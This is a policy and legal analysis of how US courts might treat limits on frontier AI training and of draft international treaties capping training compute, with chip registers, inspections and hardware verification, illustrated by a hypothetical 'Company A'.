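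Judges still defer to agencies on technical facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway's environmental effects, the Supreme Court told courts to respect an agency's reasonable factual judgements. An AI regulator could therefore expect some deference on whether a test showed dangerous hacking ability, as long as it explained its conclusion and did not ignore contrary evidence.

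Developers might instead argue that Congress had delegated too much. Congress may not hand over its power to make laws, but it may leave details to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a law that lets regulators set charges to pay for telephone and internet access. The doctrine still has support on the Court, but a statute that named the dangers and told the agency how to set a compute threshold should survive.

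### What a licensing statute should contain

A statute with the following terms would have a good chance in court:

- an express power to forbid training, internal use and release, and to order a developer to delete a model;
- a measurable trigger, such as training compute, and a principle for changing it;
- a definition that covers unfinished models;
- findings by Congress about the danger and the evidence for it;
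- published criteria, a deadline for each decision and quick access to a court;
- protection for scientific publication, so that a challenge to secrecy rules does not endanger the rest.

*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) helps the argument that a law on AI models covers unfinished ones. The Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms, partly because people use the name of a finished object for an incomplete one, as when a writer calls a draft her novel. But the gun statute also covers things that someone can readily convert into a working weapon. An AI statute with similar wording would cover unfinished models more clearly than the FRONTIER Act's phrase "was trained" does.

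Congress should also decide how quickly the agency can change its rules. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 60 and a final review another 90, for a total of 240 days, not counting drafting time. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies needs separate approval, which they say can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. Congress can waive most of these requirements. Existing exceptions for emergencies and military matters might also apply, but a developer could challenge the agency's use of them.

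### When an official refuses a permit

The government must follow a fair procedure before it deprives someone of property. A company that is refused a permit can invoke this rule only if it was entitled to the permit. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose university did not renew his one-year contract had no right to a hearing, because nothing in his contract promised him a second year.

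Clear criteria would help a licence survive a free-speech challenge, but they may also create an entitlement, because a company that meets every criterion can argue that the government must grant it a permit. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly when an entitlement begins, and to make licences expire unless the developer renews them. They doubt that courts would recognise an entitlement to a model that does not exist yet, but a developer may already have spent heavily on chips and design. No court has decided whether or when such spending creates a right.

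Officials who want to revoke a company's licence will normally have to give it notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker first. Judges weigh the company's loss, the risk of error and the public interest. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors destroy spoiled poultry first and defend their decision afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow this pattern and should survive if the government has real evidence of danger.

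Officials also need a rational reason for treating one developer worse than another. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of land in exchange for a water connection when it had required only 15 feet from her neighbours. An AI company could bring the same kind of claim if a regulator stopped it from training a model but let a rival train an equally dangerous one.

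Fines raise a newer problem, which is whether an agency can impose them without a jury. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury when regulators seek civil penalties. The Court did not overrule an older case that lets an agency impose fines for unsafe workplaces. Courts could treat frontier AI penalties like those in either case, so a statute that has ordinary courts impose them would be legally safer.

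### When a developer must destroy a finished model

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but this rarely stops the government from acting. If officials lawfully ordered a developer to delete its model weights, the developer could sue for their value but probably could not keep them.

A developer would have the best claim to compensation if officials seized its model's weights and used them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for raisins it took from farmers to support prices. But courts have let governments destroy or ban dangerous property without paying. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried an apple tree disease, without paying for the trees. In 2020, a federal appeals court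 rejected a claim for compensation by people who had to give up bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, after Maryland banned them.

A developer would answer that the cedars had a known disease, while its model might only be suspected of being dangerous. It could also say that it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training when the model was lawful. Outside the clearest cases, courts weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested and the nature of the government's action. A company that trained before the ban therefore has a much better claim than one that began afterwards. Nobody has tested either claim for an AI model, and Mark and Scher leave takings out of their analysis.

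A pause is less likely to require compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But it said halts longer than a year might deserve special scepticism, which is another reason to give a pause an end date.

Developers also claim trade secrets as property. California's AB 2013 requires them to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI has challenged the law in *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI argues in its brief that the law takes its secrets outright and also destroys their value through regulation. Other developers may reuse its constitutional arguments, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge accepted that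 datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too vaguely, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

xAI came closer to success with its claim that the law forces it to speak. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in favour of transparency from that organisation, which usually defends free speech. In CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, an advocacy group that supports the law expected a decision by the end of the year. A ruling for xAI would endanger disclosure laws, but it would say little about a ban on training, which does not require a company to reveal anything.

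### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress can almost certainly regulate AI training, even when a developer trains a model only for its own use. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for themselves, because home growing could affect the national market. A frontier training run affects national markets far more than home growing does.

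States can also pass public safety laws unless federal law overrides, or pre-empts, them. Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly, or courts can infer pre-emption when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when Congress has taken over the whole subject. A presidential order cannot pre-empt state law without a statute behind it, and Congress has not yet passed one on frontier AI.

A state's reason for passing a law can determine whether the law survives when Congress has reserved a subject for federal regulators. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Congress had already reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because California's stated concern was cost. If Congress reserved AI safety in the same way, a state might still be able to halt data centres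 to protect electricity customers.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, he created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. The task force began work in January with instructions to look for state laws that interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal law, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that a law like Colorado's is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the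 commission has no such power.

The administration's lawsuits have settled little so far. In April the government joined xAI's case against Colorado, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination but exempted some measures to promote diversity. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement law in May, before any ruling.

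In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither case concerned a limit on training. States were still passing AI laws six months after the executive order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

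Congress could settle much of this. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would clearly have covered a state ban or licence for training. States could object under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to pass laws. The sponsors could answer that their draft regulated developers directly, which Congress may do, and protected them from conflicting state rules.

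The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A training ban imposes none of these duties, though a developer could argue that it conflicted with the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power. In November Representative Trahan proposed protecting state laws stricter than the federal one. The House will have a Democratic majority in January, so her version is more likely to pass there than a general ban on state laws.

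### Interstate commerce and pork

Even when Congress has not legislated on a subject, a state law may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than its local benefits justify. xAI argued that Colorado's AI Act violates this rule, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers raise most of those pigs outside California. The Court refused to strike down a state law merely because companies in other states would have to change how they work. California could cite the case to defend a rule against selling a model in the state unless the company trained it safely.

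Developers would reply that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but nobody wants to train a separate frontier model for each state, so one strict state could control training for the whole country. That is a serious argument, but a company could keep its national model and stop offering it in California. A state could more easily defend a limit on training within its borders, as long as the limit treats local and outside companies alike. Developers could also avoid such a limit more easily, by training elsewhere.

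### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, allows the government to restrict owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and a developer in Montana could invoke it against a state agency or county that tried to halt a data centre, even if a federal court had decided that training was not speech. By the end of 2025, legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio had proposed similar measures.

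A state right-to-compute statute cannot block a federal restriction, because valid federal law overrides it. Montana's legislature could also repeal its statute or add an exception for frontier training. An amendment to a state constitution would bind that state's future legislatures but not Congress. Supporters may hope that such laws will persuade judges to recognise a national right. Mark and Scher think the present Constitution contains no right to technological innovation, and economic regulation normally needs only a rational basis. No court has yet decided how Montana's law would apply to a frontier training run.

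### Company A in court

If Congress banned training runs as large as Company A's, the company's free-speech claim would probably fail, though no precedent settles it. An agency that tried to stop the run without a clear statute would probably lose in court. California could restrict the run itself, because Congress has not yet overridden state laws on training, but Company A could move the work to another state. If a ban took effect after the run and required Company A to delete the model, the company could seek compensation, but it is uncertain whether it would succeed.

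## International agreements to cap training and how they would be verified

A developer can avoid a Californian limit on training by moving the run to Nevada, but to avoid an American limit it would need another country with enough advanced chips. American law does not bind foreign developers, but they need the same chips. Whether a national limit would work without a treaty therefore depends largely on who can get chips outside the country that adopts it.

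### How easily training could continue elsewhere

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These figures measure how far behind rivals were in 2025. A rival can catch up by copying published methods and distilling American models, but it would then have to advance without a leader to copy. A pause by the United States alone would therefore probably stop frontier progress for some months and slow it afterwards.

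The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of talent. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory. The United States and a few allies could therefore prevent most countries from hosting a frontier training run.

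China is the exception, because it has some chip factories of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was building its own supply chain and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's chip restrictions, so he had a reason to sound confident. Even if he is right, Chinese developers already hold many chips. China could therefore cause an American restriction to fail, though developers moving to Brazil or Kenya would be unlikely to do so.

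### What the draft treaty says

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body beneath it would run the system. In an urgent case, that body's director could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

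The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like one of the definitions in the Sanders–Casar bill. The treaty would presume that any unauthorised training beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a system met the definition.

Members would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than that. People could keep using these models, but any run to train them further could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

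For a run in the monitored band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safe projects, such as medical ones, even from the ceiling. Each government could therefore veto the other's medium-sized AI projects, including to hold back a commercial rival.

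Under the proposed treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

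The treaty would ban or monitor research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough that tracking them is conceivable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In the United States, an order not to publish would also have to meet the strict test for prior restraints.

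**Inspection.** A member with credible evidence of a secret project could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by relying on each country's satellites and spies, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

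**Withdrawal.** A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then pursued superintelligence, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A government determined to leave would be unlikely to give up its chips first. The United States and China also could not safely bomb each other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. The treaty between them would depend mainly on early detection and on each side's fear of restarting the race.

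### How it compares with nuclear arms control

Most of these clauses have precedents in treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

| Agreement | What it limits | Who checks | Notice to withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft AI treaty | Training compute, chips and research | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors | 12 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Three months |
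| START I (1991) | American and Soviet warheads, missiles and bombers | Each side inspected the other | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | An international organisation | 90 days |

Nuclear treaties show that enemies can accept intrusive checks. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of START I. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years and weigh the vehicles that came out. The United States and the Soviet Union also set a precedent for a numerical cap in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

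But a training run gives off no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test, which let each side estimate the test's size without entering the other's territory. Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed, but no one can show that every copy of a model's weights is gone. Chips also have far more civilian uses than warheads.

An AI treaty may also have to work better than nuclear treaties have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI treaty would have to prevent every country from building one.

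### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would check that each country was regulating its frontier developers properly, and also promote research and share the benefits of AI. A second agreement would bar countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. The agency could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and moving on to trial inspections of data centres.

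This system would license frontier training rather than end it. Belfield even suggests that the United States and its allies conduct frontier training runs jointly, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage. Countries that depend on imported chips would have a strong reason to join. China would have less reason, because it is building its own chip supply and the arrangement is centered on its rivals.

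Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme. The agency then developed stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI agency would need such powers from the start.

### How a treaty would bind companies

A treaty binds governments, which must then pass laws that bind companies. The draft treaty would require each member to forbid excessive training runs within its jurisdiction and to set penalties for banned research. Congress has passed laws to carry out treaties before, including the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and amendments to the Clean Air Act that implemented the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China would need new rules too, because its measures on generative AI do not limit the size of training runs.

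In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve the treaty. Congress would then normally have to pass a statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically become enforceable domestic law. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so companies could still bring free speech and property claims.

If the technical body lowered the compute limit, the new limit might not bind American companies until Congress or an authorised agency adopted it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding American law. Congress could largely solve this problem by telling an agency to adopt such changes quickly, within bounds set by the statute.

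### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and whether anyone has hidden others. Chip registers, sales records and visits to data centres would show where many of the chips are, at least at large sites. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, though their registration limit is only 16.

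Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's ceiling. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach that ceiling in about 12 days, but would need about 15 years for a run like Company A's. Verification could therefore catch a secret run at today's frontier much more reliably than it could enforce the ceiling, though that advantage would shrink as algorithms improved.

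Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing by measuring power use and network traffic, installing tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see if the results match. Training has usually needed much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so slower cables could prevent training while still letting the chips answer questions. Using slower cables is becoming less reliable, because companies keep publishing ways to train models across poorly connected sites.

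Devices built into the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set amount of computation or need a regularly renewed licence to keep running, but acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. The treaty draft relies on an estimate that versions able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be available in months. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to data centres, and members would have to switch off any chips that could not be verified. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, because a government may refuse to let a rival inside even if it is hiding nothing.

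### "The Closing Window"

These difficulties may get worse. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments could decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. He lists 15 ways this might happen, and judges five almost impossible to reverse and six difficult. For example, chips could spread to too many places to track, better algorithms could make small clusters dangerous, or society could come to depend too heavily on AI to accept a halt.

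The argument for capping training is that stopping a training run is much easier than controlling a dangerous model once it exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters, and its developer could not convince a rival government that it had deleted every copy.

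Barnett's evidence is mainly trends, such as chip smuggling, growing chip stocks in smaller countries and published research on training across scattered sites. It shows that restraint is getting harder, but not when it would become impossible. He concedes that nobody can identify that point and concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would have supported acting at almost any time in the past, so the case for acting now depends on how burdensome the measures would be.

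The restraint he describes depends on frontier training needing large amounts of computing power, and it would be harder to agree on if the United States and China lost their dominance. His 15 ways include both a fall in the computing power needed and the loss of that dominance. The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that existing models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. Anthropic's models may meet that definition, since METR estimates that they already speed up the company's progress. If they do, a treaty that covered only training would be too weak.

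Barnett's immediate proposals are modest compared with a ban. Governments would track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring devices, exchange information with each other, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. But he also wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would give the largest cloud companies even more control. Keeping the supply chain concentrated may also conflict with existing policy, since restrictions on chip sales give China a reason to build factories that no treaty yet covers.

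### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, and the first AI dialogue took place by late September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, China published a list of outcomes that includes a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

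A third understanding concerns military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. A drone that chose a minor target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

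None of this limits training, registers chips or provides for inspections. The treaty draft includes a possible five-stage path to a full agreement, with secure communication channels at the second stage. The incident channel would fit there, but that stage also includes advance notice of large training runs, which neither government has promised.

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would keep watch instead (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects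 international regulation of AI*, 2026). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he was rejecting (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

His objection has some force against the treaty draft, which would let a Chinese inspector stop an American company's training run. It has less force against the idea of a treaty, because the United States would have to consent to it and would hold a veto on the council. Domestic enforcement also has a limit, since the Justice Department cannot stop a training run in China.

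### A treaty first, or acting alone first

People who want a treaty before any country halts training argue that a country that stops alone gives up its lead, and with it much of its bargaining power. Its rivals could promise to follow and then keep training. If the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence first, stopping alone might only change who that is, and the more cautious developers would have stopped.

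Those who favor national limits before a treaty reply that treaties take too long. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. They also argue that a country that has not restricted its own companies is poorly placed to ask others to restrict theirs. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. It gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972.

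The biological weapons treaty supports both sides. American restraint helped produce it, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. A similar failure with AI could be much worse.

Whether a country should legislate before or after a treaty probably depends on the measure. A country loses little by registering its chips, requiring notice of large training runs and giving an official the power to stop one, and it would need all of these to carry out a treaty anyway. The benefit of a long ban on frontier training, however, depends heavily on what China does. Congress could pass such a ban now but have it take effect only when China adopts a comparable limit that inspectors can check. That would show China what it would get in return, though it would also let China decide when the American ban began. Someone who thinks the next training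 run could be catastrophic would reject that delay and have good reason to prefer even a short halt by one country.

### Company A under a treaty

The draft treaty would forbid Company A's run, and the company could not easily move it abroad, because members would control the chips and normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Company A could still train a model of up to 10²⁴ FLOP if American and Chinese inspectors both approved. Nothing that the United States and China agreed in 2026 would affect the run. If only the United States banned the run, Company A would have to stop, but a Chinese rival with enough chips could train a similar model.
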